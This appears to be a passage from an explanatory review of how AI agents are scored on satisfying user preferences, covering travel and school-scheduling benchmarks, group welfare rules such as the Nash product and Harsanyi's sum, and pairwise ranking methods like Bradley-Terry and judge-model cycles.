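The researchers put the gap between feasible and near-optimal answers at about 20 points, but it depends on the cutoff for near-optimal. Over five runs, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 68% for feasibility, 53% for the top 20%, 40% for the top 10% and 34% for the top 5%, so the gap ranges from 15 to 34 points. It also looks less serious when compared with chance, because half of this model's feasible answers were in the top 5%, while only about one in twenty random feasible choices would be.

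For some commercial models, the gap widens when the search is harder. When a trip needs flights as well as a hotel, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash still usually meet the hard constraints but find one of the best itineraries less often. A later version of the study adds Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026. Sonnet 4.6 reached the top 10% on 57% of tasks, and on 66% when it could write programs to search. Stronger models now exist, so the size of the gap is dated.

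Qin and colleagues attribute this shortfall mainly to agents looking at too few offers. In one case, a user was free to travel at any time in August, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked only two dates without giving a reason. Looking at more offers doesn't always help, though. Without code, Sonnet 4.6 seldom ran more than 30 distinct searches, and when it did, it reached the top 5% less often. Conflicting wishes can't explain the shortfall, because the benchmark compares the agent only with itineraries that exist, and the simulated users say outright that they want the cheapest option or the most features.

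### What a percentile hides

A percentile measures how many options are better than the chosen one, but not how much better they are. Suppose a town has 100 acceptable hotels with utilities between 0.78 and 0.80. An agent that picks the worst one ranks last, but the traveller loses only 0.02 in utility. In another town, one hotel has a utility of 0.80 and the other 99 are below 0.30. An agent that picks the second-best hotel is in the top 2%, but the traveller loses more than half of the attainable utility.

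In COMPASS tasks, the number of feasible packages affects how strict a top-5% cutoff is. One user wants the cheapest six-night stay near Death Valley for at most $1,400. There are 51 feasible packages, so the top 5% is only two packages, and the cheapest costs $1,062.60. If three packages cost less than $1,080, an agent that books one for $1,080 misses the top 5%, although the user pays only $17.40 more than necessary. For a trip to Arches with 19,589 feasible packages, the top 5% contains almost 980, and some of these may be noticeably worse than the best.

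Percentiles have the advantage of needing only a ranking, so an evaluator who trusts the order of the options but not the numbers can use them without implying false precision. When the utilities are explicit, as they are here, users would learn more about how much they lose from the agent's mistakes if the score were an average shortfall in dollars or in wishes met.

### School schedules with known utilities

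The agents in COMPASS know what to optimise. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, test agents that have to discover this by talking to the user. The task is to assign each of ten San Francisco schools to one of three start times, which allows 3¹⁰ = 59,049 schedules. The 436 simulated users play parents, principals, administrators and transport coordinators. Each has a utility function of the form

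U = w₁ × start time of the user's own school + w₂ × load target met + w₃ × stability target met

The start time earns 0, 0.5 or 1, and the load and stability targets each earn 0 or 1. The load target limits how many students start at the same time, which affects the number of buses. The stability target limits how far start times move on average. The simulated users never reveal the formula. A parent might say "Drop-off before 8 is tough for our family" and leave the agent to work out the rest.

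An agent's score is the utility it achieves as a share of the best attainable utility. The table shows results for an agent built on GPT-4.1, with a prompt and tools designed for this task.

| Test | Average share of the best | Best schedule reached |
|---|---|---|
| Default schedule, unchanged | 0.56 | 8.3% |
| Single exchange | 0.70 | 16.7% |
| Single exchange, user told to share everything | 0.75 | 26.3% |
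| Conversation | 0.93 | 65.1% |

An average of 0.70 is less impressive than it sounds, because leaving the schedule alone earns 0.56. This is clearer if the default schedule replaces the worst option in the position formula. By that measure, the single exchange closed 32% of the distance from the default to the best schedule, and the conversation closed 84%.

Drossman and colleagues argue that users often discover what they care about only when they see a proposal. For example, a user may ask for a later start and object to the crowded buses only after seeing the resulting schedule. This would explain why telling users to share everything at the start helped so little.

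But the comparison also favours conversations in two ways. The researchers count the best schedule that came up at any point, so a conversation gives the agent several attempts. They also give each simulated user a tool that reports whether a schedule is the best attainable one. A real user has no such tool and might stop too early or keep haggling over a schedule that can't be improved. The success rate was 76.1% for users who spoke precisely and got detailed feedback from the tool, but 44.0% for vague speakers who learned only whether they had reached the best schedule, which is still more than most people would know.

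Using the newer GPT-5 made little difference to the specially designed agent, which then reached the best schedule in 63.3% of conversations. An agent without the special prompt and tools, similar to an ordinary chatbot, improved from 31.4% with GPT-4.1 to 44.7% with GPT-5.

Both research teams can compute the best result because they have a closed list of options and a utility function written in advance. An evaluator on a live booking site has neither. Some benchmarks, such as GroupTravelBench, work without a computed optimum, while *ACCORD* specifies beforehand which fallback the user would accept.

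### Tests that remove, rank or plant conflicts

Another way to make full marks attainable is to remove the conflicts. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 307 household tasks, such as getting wrinkles out of a suit. Before the test, a model deletes preferences that contradict each other or together rule out every option, such as a user's dislike of both quiet and noisy places. During the test, the agent learns about a limit only when its plan breaks it. It might propose an iron and hear that there is none in the house, then propose another tool and hear that the user worries about high heat.

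Because these conflicts are gone, Liu and colleagues can use an all-or-nothing score without penalising agents for failing to do the impossible. The best model, GPT-5, succeeded on 67.75% of tasks at the middle difficulty, which have about 20 limits on the available tools and 22 user preferences each. About two-thirds of its failures were plans that met all of these limits and preferences but fell short on feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness or safety. Because of this design, the score doesn't measure how an agent chooses between preferences when it can't satisfy both.

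*Flex-TravelPlanner* (Oh, Kim and Oh, 2025) keeps conflicting requests in the test and decides in advance which should take priority. In 134 scenarios, the user first sets a budget and then adds a preference, such as eating at a certain kind of restaurant twice "if possible". The researchers set each budget too low to cover the preference. The budget is a hard constraint, so the right plan stays within it and drops the preference. GPT-4o did this in 10.4% of cases, and in 59.0% it satisfied the preference and broke the budget. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 5.2% and 61.9%. Both models are now old, so these numbers are of historical interest.

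Oh and colleagues had to count these cases separately because the micro pass rate they use elsewhere in the study, like TravelPlanner's, gives the same score to a plan that exceeds the budget to include a restaurant the user wants and a plan that skips the restaurant to stay within budget. A gate would fix this if the budget were a hard limit, but when both preferences are soft, the evaluator has to know how much the user values each.

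Zhang and colleagues, whose restaurant example came up earlier, plant a trade-off in each task that the user would accept but the request rules out. They score plans against a different reference point, the best plan that the original request allows. A plan is acceptable if it respects the user's deal-breaker and its utility is at least

U(best plan under the original request) − 0.05

Suppose the traveller had stated the ten-minute walk as a strict rule. Only agent B's hotel meets it. That hotel has a utility of 0.50, so the threshold is 0.45 and all four hotels are acceptable. Scoring by the original request would fail the other three, even though the traveller would prefer any of them to agent B's.

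An agent in this test revises the request, and a separate planner then searches for a plan that fits the new version. The researchers score a revision by how well the plans it allows match the acceptable ones. Each plan counts in proportion to its distance from the threshold, so hotel D would count for 0.35 and agent B's hotel for 0.05. Wrongly excluding an excellent plan therefore lowers the score more than excluding a barely acceptable one, which avoids the weakness of percentiles.

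On the 88 travel tasks, the planner found an acceptable plan 12% of the time with the original request, 55% when the researchers added the planted trade-off, and 10% to 47% with the agents' own revisions. The agents included recent models such as Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.6. Even the best revision allowed only 32% of the acceptable plans by weight, compared with 54% for the planted trade-off. Each task has just one planted trade-off, so the results may not hold for requests in which several interact.

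### Should naming the conflict earn credit?

In one conversation that Drossman and colleagues recorded, a principal wants a 9:30 start for one school and smaller changes across the district. The agent replies that with the 9:30 start, the average change can't go below 16 minutes. It offers to relax that limit, try an earlier start for the school, or protect only certain schools from disruption. The principal now knows how much change the late start would require across the district and can decide whether it is worth it.

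Agents often don't mention conflicts between preferences unprompted. In the tests by He and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Sonnet asked for clarification about 36% of the contradictions, and it resolved another 9% itself and said so. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) tested five small and mid-sized models on pairs of opposing roles, such as advising as both a buyer and a seller. The models acknowledged a conflict in 72% of cases when asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, but in only 22% while doing a task. Opposing roles aren't the same as a user's conflicting wishes, but here too the models recognised more conflicts than they mentioned.

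One possible view is that asking needs no credit of its own, because it pays off in a better result. Suppose an agent doesn't know whether the traveller gives the weight of 5 to quiet and 2 to the station, or the other way round. With the first set of weights, hotel D has a utility of 0.80 and agent B's hotel 0.50. With the second, the numbers are reversed. If the agent thinks that quiet matters more with probability p, where p is at least 0.5, booking hotel D gives an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.3p. Asking first guarantees 0.80, so the question is worth

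0.80 − (0.5 + 0.3p) = 0.3 × (1 − p)

That is 0.15 when the agent has no idea and 0.03 when it is 90% sure. If the evaluator deducts 0.05 for each question, the agent gains by asking in the first case and by booking straight away in the second. The deduction only works if someone answers the question. In a test with a single exchange, an agent that asks has booked nothing and scores 0, so the evaluator must either answer the question or grade it.

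Scoring only the result ignores whether the agent told the user about the conflict. An agent that guesses correctly and books hotel D without comment gets full marks, but the traveller never learns that no quiet hotel near the station was available. Someone who knew might have changed the dates or stayed in another town. That is a good reason to record disclosure separately from the quality of the booking, as Lee and colleagues do. They label whether a response acknowledges the conflict, how it resolves it and which side it favours. The last label was needed because 35% of the responses that looked like compromises leaned towards one side. When the roles were buyer and seller, 62% of the compromises favoured the buyer.

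If agents get credit for disclosing conflicts, they may report conflicts everywhere. *PACE* (Kim, Jang and Kim, 2026) guards against this by including requests that look similar but have no conflict. The agent has to find the relevant facts among roughly 2,000 about the user and people close to them. For example, a user asks for a seafood restaurant to visit with a friend whose shellfish allergy is among the stored facts. A response passes only if it reaches the right verdict for the right reason. An agent that objects to everything therefore fails all the harmless requests, and a vague warning fails even when there is a conflict.

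How an agent asks about preferences also matters. Using Gemini 3.6 Flash and the same limit on feedback in both cases, Zhang and colleagues compared asking users about their preferences with showing them, one at a time, plans that broke the original request. The planner found an acceptable plan in 22% of tasks after questions and in 35% after concrete plans. Gemini did about as well as with concrete plans, at 31% to 36%, when it could choose how to use the feedback. An agent may therefore deserve less credit for asking "Do you care more about noise or distance?" than for asking "The quiet hotel is twenty minutes from the station, and the one next to the station is above a nightclub. Which would you prefer?"

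## What changes when the preferences belong to several people?

Suppose the traveller shares the trip with a friend who mainly wants to be near the station. The friend's weights are 0.10 for quiet, 0.42 for the station, 0.20 for price and 0.28 for the gym. A weighted sum gives each hotel's utility for each person, including hotel D, which the agents overlooked. To choose one hotel for both, an evaluator also has to compare one person's satisfaction with the other's.

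| | Hotel A | Hotel B | Hotel C | Hotel D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller's utility | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Friend's utility | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Sum | 1.00 | **1.40** | 1.20 | 1.38 |
| Utility of the worse-off person | 0.30 | 0.50 | **0.60** | 0.58 |
| Nash product (one utility times the other) | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.36 | **0.46** |

Each rule picks a different hotel. Leximin, which differs from the worst-off rule only when there is a tie, also picks hotel C.

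### What each rule needs to know about the users

Both scales in the table run from 0, when the hotel meets none of the person's wishes, to 1, when it meets all of them. This assumes that going from the worst hotel to the best matters equally to both people. If the friend hardly cares about hotels, perhaps their utilities should be half as large. The traveller's zero is just as debatable, because even the worst hotel might be worth something to them. The next table shows which hotel each rule picks after such changes.

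| Rule | Original scales | Friend's utilities halved | 0.2 added to the traveller's utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | B | D | B |
| Worst-off person, or leximin | C | B | B |
| Nash product | D | D | B |

Summing people's scores requires a common unit, but each person's zero can be anywhere, because adding 0.2 to all of the traveller's scores raises every hotel's total equally. *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Harsanyi, 2008) gives the example of a spare concert ticket. Someone who gives it to the friend who would enjoy it most is comparing gains, and doesn't need to know which friend is happier overall.

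The worst-off rule needs to know who is worse off, but not by how much. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, show that leximin's ranking stays the same when any one increasing transformation, such as squaring, is applied to everyone's utilities. The same transformation can change a ranking based on the sum of utilities.

The Nash product does not require people's utilities to share a unit. Halving the friend's utilities halves every product, so the order stays the same. *FairFRESH* (2026), on recommending food to households, proves this for any number of people. The rule comes from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, which *Nash's bargaining problem and the scale-invariant Hirsch citation index* (2023) summarises. Two people have to agree on one of the available pairs of utilities, and Nash's solution is the pair with the largest product.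 The product does need a meaningful zero for each person. In bargaining, zero is what each person gets if they fail to agree, which for a holiday might mean staying at home.

The three rules belong to one family of averages, as *Budget-feasible Maximum Nash Social Welfare Allocation is Almost Envy-free* (2020) explains:

M = ((u₁^p + … + uₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

When p = 1, the power mean of n people's utilities is their ordinary average, which ranks results as the sum does. It approaches the nth root of the Nash product as p approaches 0, and the lowest utility as p falls towards minus infinity. The Nash product therefore gives more weight to people who are badly off than the sum does, but less than the worst-off rule.

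Blackorby and Bossert explain why an evaluator who wants to rank all results needs some way to compare people's utilities. If the ranking must not change when anyone's utility scale is stretched or shifted independently of the others, no rule can both treat people alike and always prefer a result that is better for everyone. Pareto dominance avoids this comparison but leaves many results unranked. Among the hotels here, it rules out only A, which D beats for both people.

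### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

*Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) gives the best-known argument for adding utilities. It assumes that each person values a gamble at its expected utility, the average of the possible utilities weighted by their probabilities, and that the group's ranking also follows expected utility. It also assumes that two gambles are equally good for the group if they are equally good for everyone, and that one is better for the group if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody.

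The proof is short in the version by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, which goes roughly as follows. Put each person's worst result at 0 and best at 1. Write G(a, b) for the group's utility when the traveller gets a and the friend gets b, and set G(0, 0) = 0. Then compare two coin tosses:

- Heads gives (a, b) and tails gives (0, 0).
- Heads gives (a, 0) and tails gives (0, b).

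In both tosses, the traveller has an even chance of a or 0, and the friend has an even chance of b or 0. Neither of them has a reason to prefer one toss, so the tosses are equally good for the group:

½G(a, b) + ½G(0, 0) = ½G(a, 0) + ½G(0, b)

This simplifies to G(a, b) = G(a, 0) + G(0, b). A utility of a also means that the traveller would accept, in exchange, a gamble that gives them their best result with probability a and their worst otherwise. The friend gets 0 either way, so the group's ranking follows the traveller's, and G(a, 0) = a × G(1, 0). The same holds for the friend, which gives

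G(a, b) = a × G(1, 0) + b × G(0, 1)

The group's utility is therefore a weighted sum of the two people's utilities.

The step with the coin tosses is open to challenge. In the first toss, the travellers do well or badly together, while in the second, one of them is certain to get their worst result. Someone who cares about equality could prefer the first toss even though neither traveller does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that, when outcomes are certain, some philosophers accept Harsanyi's premise about what is good for everyone, but they reject it for gambles.

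The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, that these utilities reflect attitudes to gambles and may not measure how well off people are. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, two people with a well-being of 5 each have a total utility of about 4.5, while two people with 10 and 0 have about 3.2. Adding utilities therefore favours the equal outcome, even though total well-being is 10 in both cases.

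The argument also does not determine the weights G(1, 0) and G(0, 1). To make them equal, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk further assume that well-being is comparable and that it makes no difference to the group who has which level. An evaluator who accepts the argument knows to add utilities but still has to decide how much each user counts. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* uses rules fixed in advance. For example, a chief executive's instruction overrides an engineer's when they conflict, while people trying to schedule a meeting count equally.

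### How GroupTravelBench scores a group

In GroupTravelBench, their May 2026 benchmark, Cheng and colleagues add utilities with equal weights. In each of the 650 tasks, an agent plans a trip of two to seven days in a group chat with two to six simulated users. Each user has about 23 preferences, mentions one to three of them at the start, and seldom reveals more unless the agent asks.

A plan earns 2 points for satisfying a "must" and 1 for satisfying a "prefer". It loses 2 points for violating a "reject" and 1 for violating an "avoid". An unmet "must" or "prefer" scores 0, as does a respected "reject" or "avoid". The plan also loses 2 points for exceeding a user's limit on spending or daily activity. A user's utility is the total, which can be negative.

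The benchmark keeps three tables of preferences for each user: the original preferences, the agent's beliefs about them, and the preferences that remain after compromises. Only the last table counts towards utility. If a user agrees to take high-speed rail, rail becomes a "must" in that table, and a plan that uses it earns the full 2 points. A compromise therefore doesn't lower the user's score, even if they agreed reluctantly. Each user can compromise at most twice, so the agent can't make the same easy-going person give way every time. Compromises were rare. DeepSeek-V4-Pro obtained the most, averaging 0.65 per task.

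The penalty for splitting the group for part of a day is one point for each subgroup beyond the first. The two main scores are:

group utility = (sum of the users' utilities − split penalties) ÷ number of users

group fairness = 100 × lowest user's utility ÷ highest user's utility

Splitting the group in two for an afternoon raises the score if it lets one person see a "must" that the group would otherwise skip, because the "must" adds 2 points and the split subtracts 1. The split penalty does not affect fairness.

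Group utility has no known maximum to compare a score against. To express it as a share of the best attainable utility, Cheng and colleagues would have to find the best itinerary for each group, and there are too many feasible itineraries to search. They therefore report utility separately and average only the other measures. All nine models scored higher utility on the hard tasks than on the easy ones. This doesn't mean they planned better, because hard tasks have longer trips with more cities and therefore more wishes to earn points for.

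### Nine models in four different orders

The table gives each model's score, with its rank in brackets. A plan is valid if it passes nine checks of practical feasibility. The judge model grades how the agent handled the conversation and the planning.

| Model | Group utility | Group fairness | Valid plans | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10.47 (1) | 54.2 (1) | 8% (2) | 92.3 (1) |
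| Qwen3.6-Max | 9.66 (2) | 52.1 (2) | 7% (3) | 57.3 (4) |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 8.63 (3) | 44.9 (7) | 12% (1) | 62.2 (3) |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 7.35 (4) | 49.0 (3) | 3% (4) | 45.4 (5) |
| GPT-5.1 | 7.21 (5) | 48.1 (5) | 1% (5=) | 85.2 (2) |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 6.97 (6) | 41.9 (8) | 1% (5=) | 43.7 (6) |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 6.20 (7) | 48.6 (4) | 1% (5=) | 21.3 (9) |
| Qwen3-4B, instruct | 6.12 (8) | 41.7 (9) | 1% (5=) | 22.9 (8) |
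| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 5.72 (9) | 47.6 (6) | 0% (9) | 24.8 (7) |

GPT-5.1 ranked second on the judge model's scores but only fifth on utility, a difference that is still informative even though newer models have come out. The two measures cover different things because Cheng and colleagues instructed the judge not to grade anything the rules already checked. GPT-5.1 handled the conversation well but identified only 31% of the users' preferences, compared with 64% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

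Of the nine models, Qwen3.5-Plus ranks third on utility, seventh on fairness (with an average score of 44.9) and first on valid plans. It produced a plan in only 73.2% of its runs, so its position depends on how the averages treat missing plans. If missing plans count as zeros, the plans it did produce average about 61 on fairness, which would be the highest of the nine after the same correction for every model. If the averages leave missing plans out, the plans it produced average 44.9 and were less even than those of most other models.

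Neither the utility score nor the fairness score requires a plan to be feasible, so an itinerary can score high on utility even if nobody could follow it exactly as written. Even the best model's plans usually failed a feasibility check. The most common fault was a missing journey between two places in the same city, which a real group could often fix by taking a taxi.

### Testing the fairness ratio

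Suppose a plan gives two users utilities of 4 and 8. The table shows how the measures respond to three changes.

| Utilities | Sum | Lowest utility | Nash product | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 8 | 12 | 4 | 32 | 50 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 4 | 20 | 80 |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 100 |
| 5 and 7 | 12 | 5 | 35 | 71 |

Moving from (4, 8) to (4, 5) raises fairness from 50 to 80, although one user loses 3 points and the other gains nothing. At (3, 3), both users are worse off, but the fairness score is perfect. The ratio therefore violates even the weak Pareto principle, which Blackorby and Bossert define as requiring that a result better for everyone rank higher.

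A measure can favour equality without rewarding changes that harm someone and benefit nobody. Moving from (4, 8) to (5, 7) transfers a point from the better-off user to the worse-off one and raises the Nash product, which multiplies the users' utilities, from 32 to 35. *Nash Welfare Guarantees for Fair and Efficient Coverage* (2022) lists this response to transfers among the product's fairness properties. When utilities are positive, the product also falls whenever someone loses and nobody gains.

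The ratio stops making sense at zero and below. If both users have a utility of 0, it is undefined. If one has 0, the score is 0 whether the other has 1 or 20. With utilities of −2 and −2 it is 100, and with −8 and −2 it is 400, so the less equal and worse result looks four times as fair. (The Nash product has trouble here too, because two negative utilities multiply to a positive number.)

Even when all utilities are positive, the ratio requires a common unit and a common zero. Cheng and colleagues provide both by giving every user the same number of points per wish, but users with longer lists can earn more. If one user's wishes are worth 4 points in total and another's 8, a plan that satisfies every wish has a fairness of only 50.

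The average fairness ratio also fell as groups grew, from about 75 for groups of two to about 35 for groups of six. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of coordinating more people. But the gap between the lowest and highest utility tends to widen as more users are added. If users' utilities were independent random numbers between 0 and some maximum, the average ratio would be 1/n for n users, or 50 for two and 17 for six. Some of the decline would therefore occur even if agents served each person equally well in large and small groups.

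Low fairness scores are also weak evidence that the models can't share benefits evenly, because the agents were instructed to maximise the total score across all users. An agent following that instruction would lower one user's score by 2 points to raise another's by 3.

Despite these problems, the ratio may be worth reporting beside total utility. The sum is 12 for both (6, 6) and (1, 11), while the ratio is 100 for the first and 9 for the second. The ratio's worst flaw is that it can rise when one user loses and nobody gains, as in the move from (4, 8) to (4, 5), but the drop in average utility from 6 to 4.5 shows the loss. Readers need both numbers for each task, because averages over 650 tasks can hide a loss in one task behind a gain in another. Reporting the lowest utility instead of the ratio would also reveal a neglected user, and it would never reward a plan for making someone worse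 off.

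## How do pairwise judgments become a score, and what do they leave out?

A traveller who can't say whether a hotel deserves 0.6 or 0.7 for quiet may still know which of two hotels they prefer. Pairwise judgment requires only that choice, so the evaluator needs no weights or rule for combining scores.

### Why judges compare

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone set out the theory behind this method in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). When people rate the seriousness of crimes, one person's 7 may be another's 5, but they don't need a common scale to say which of two crimes is worse. Thurstone assumed that a person's impression of the same thing varies around a fixed average, and that the person picks whichever thing makes the stronger impression at that moment. The closer the average impressions of two things are, the more often the person's choice between them changes, so the rate at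 which people prefer one to the other shows how far apart the two are.

Comparisons can also reveal trade-offs. In 1930, Thurstone asked a woman to compare a bundle such as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes with more than 200 others (Moscati, 2004, *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*). Her choices between hats and shoes, and between hats and overcoats, predicted her trade-offs between shoes and overcoats fairly well. Economists objected that she was choosing among imaginary goods. The experiment also took hundreds of comparisons from one person, while most evaluators today collect a few from each of many people.

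### The Bradley-Terry score

Bradley and Terry (1952), in *Rank Analysis of Incomplete Block Designs*, proposed a similar model with simpler mathematics. It works with odds, the probability that an agent wins divided by the probability that it loses. The model assumes that odds multiply. If agent P beats agent Q at 2 to 1, and Q beats agent R at 3 to 1, then P beats R at 6 to 1. Logarithms turn this into addition:

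ln odds(P over R) = ln odds(P over Q) + ln odds(Q over R)

Now pick any agent as a reference, and let each agent's strength s be the log of its odds against the reference. The log odds between any two agents i and j are then sᵢ − sⱼ, which gives

probability that i beats j = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The evaluator chooses the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If agent P wins 70 of 100 comparisons with agent Q, and p is its chance of winning each one, the probability of the results is proportional to p⁷⁰ × (1 − p)³⁰. This is highest at p = 0.70, so P leads by ln(70/30), or about 0.85. The Elo scale uses 400 times the base-10 logarithm, which makes the lead 147 points. Evaluators often add a constant such as 1,000 to every score. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls such rescaling "purely cosmetic". The margin of error matters more,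 because after 100 comparisons the 95% confidence interval for P's lead runs from about 73 to 221 points.

With more than two agents, the best-fitting strengths make each agent's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Suppose P beats Q in 70 of 100 comparisons and Q beats R in 70 of 100, but P beats R in only 60 of 100. If odds multiplied, P would beat R about 84% of the time. The fitted model puts P about 72 points above Q and Q about 72 above R, which predicts that P beats Q 60% of the time and R 70% of the time. But P actually did better against Q than against R. One number per agent can't describe results that depend on the opponent in this way.

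### Arena and the Remote Labor Index

The best-known use of the Bradley-Terry model is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Users enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site uses Bradley-Terry because it is well proven, quick to compute and easy to extend.

*AI大模型周榜* (IT之家, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking for November 16 to 22, 2026, with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520. Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh with 1,503, and Kimi K3 was 22nd with 1,488. A 7-point lead means winning only 51% of the time, and the 39 points between first and 22nd mean winning 56% of the time. Distinguishing a 7-point lead from a tie with 95% confidence would take about 9,500 direct comparisons, although comparisons with other models also help. IT之家 notes that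 gaps within the margin of error count as ties.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, instead compares agents with a fixed opponent, a human professional. Agents attempt real paid freelance projects, and the score is the share of projects on which their work is at least as good as the professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at launch. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in results that Anthropic released in November 2026.

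The two scales treat equal quality differently. If judges could never tell an agent's work from a professional's, the agent would score 100% on the Remote Labor Index, whereas two indistinguishable models on Arena would have the same rating. The index has the advantage of comparing agents with professionals, a standard that is meaningful to clients. But it doesn't show whether the other 58.7% of Fable's projects needed a small correction or were useless.

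### How several criteria produce a cycle

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that agents can be put in order, and a judge with several criteria may not have an order. Consider three hotels that rank as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet | X | Y | Z |
| Station | Y | Z | X |
| Price | Z | X | Y |

A judge compares three hotels on quiet, price and distance to the station, and picks whichever is better on more criteria. The judge prefers X to Y for quiet and price, Y to Z for quiet and distance, and Z to X for price and distance. Each hotel wins one comparison and loses one, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score. This cycle arises because the judge counts criteria and ignores the size of each difference, and it can't occur if the judge adds up each hotel's degrees of satisfaction instead.

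May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, reported an experiment with this structure. He asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. From best to worst, the partners were ordered X, Y, Z on intelligence, Y, Z, X on beauty and Z, X, Y on wealth. According to Moscati, 17 students (27%) chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, as the majority rule predicts. If they had been guessing, about half of the cycles should have gone the other way. Occasional slips are harder to rule out, because a student whose true order was X, Y, Z would produce the same cycle by mistakenly choosing Z over X. The students also could not say that they were indifferent.

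The sociologist Arnold Rose argued in 1957 that most cycles are due to carelessness. He had 74 students judge which crime was more serious in every pair drawn from 13 crimes, and repeated the test two months later. All but three students produced cycles, but more than 90% of the cycles from the first test did not recur. This is compatible with May's experiment, because Rose's students judged only seriousness, while May had arranged three criteria to conflict. In *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018), Butler and Pogrebna also designed choices to produce cycles, using sets of lotteries for which a cycle could be the most common pattern.

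Cycles also appear in benchmark data. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compares language models by which one does better on at least two of three metrics, chosen from a list that includes accuracy, running time and length of output. It finds that cycles are widespread when the metrics combine accuracy and efficiency.

### Cycles in judge models

To measure how consistent a judge is, an evaluator can have it compare every pair of options and count the circular triples. In any triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats the other two. If wᵢ is the number of options that option i beats, the count is therefore

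circular triples = all triples − sum over options of wᵢ(wᵢ − 1) ÷ 2

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) recommend dividing the number of circular triples by the largest possible number and subtracting the result from 1. The resulting coefficient is 1 for a judge without cycles. A judge that flips a coin for every pair makes a quarter of all triples circular on average, which gives a coefficient close to 0 when there are many options.

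Measured rates of circular judgments vary widely. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a model called JEV compared 80 responses in every possible pair, and 639 of the 82,160 triples (0.8%) were circular, for a coefficient of 0.97. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which tests judges on long answers to questions, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports cycles on 4% to 8.5% of instructions with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. With the older GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23%, not much better than random choice.

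A low overall rate of cycles can hide documents that have many. The four judges in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) had cycles in only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one. On the worst document, 30.4% of one judge's triples were cycles. Each document had 16 outputs to compare, which makes 560 triples. Even the lowest rate would put four or five cycles in every document if they were spread evenly, so they must be concentrated in the documents that are hard to judge.

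Many of these cycles may come from pairs that are really ties. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six judge models compare school texts and student essays, showing each pair in both orders. When they counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order, no judge produced a strict cycle. Most of the verdict changes were on close pairs. On the school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 96% of the pairs that human ratings placed furthest apart and 66% of the closest pairs.

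These changes do little harm to a Bradley-Terry ranking. If two texts differ in strength by d, reversing one verdict changes the log-likelihood of the data by d, so a reversal on a close pair barely matters. The small model Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on only 22% of all pairs of school texts, yet its ranking correlated with the human one at 0.68, almost the same as GPT-5.4-nano's 0.69. This is less reassuring for a leaderboard of the best agents, where most pairs are close. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that automatic rankings become much less reliable when the systems perform similarly.

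Consistency within one run also doesn't guarantee stable results across runs. Pokharel and colleagues had three models prioritise people for housing support or emergency care. Llama always had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next. Neither measure would detect a consistently biased judge.

### Comparisons lose intensity

A vote for the slightly better of two answers counts as much as a vote for the only usable one. Suppose 60% of users value answer P at 0.6 and answer Q at 0.5, while the other 40% value P at 0.1 and Q at 0.9. P wins 60% of the comparisons, but its mean utility is 0.40, compared with 0.66 for Q. Choosing P over Q gives each user in the majority 0.1 more utility and each user in the minority 0.8 less.

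More votes would not help. If the minority valued P at 0.5 and Q at 0.6 instead, the votes would be the same, but P would have the higher mean, 0.56 to 0.54. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that when the data omit something that affects people's choices, such as who is voting, no method can always recover the order of mean utilities, even from unlimited comparisons. Their example is a chatbot for university applicants whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for students from low-income families, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the applicants who need the money.

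Ignoring intensity is sometimes an advantage, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. They also show that scores from pairwise judgments still rank options by mean utility if people's deviations from the average are random in the same way for every option. Conflicting preferences break this condition, because users who need quiet and users who need to be near the station deviate in opposite directions on different hotels.

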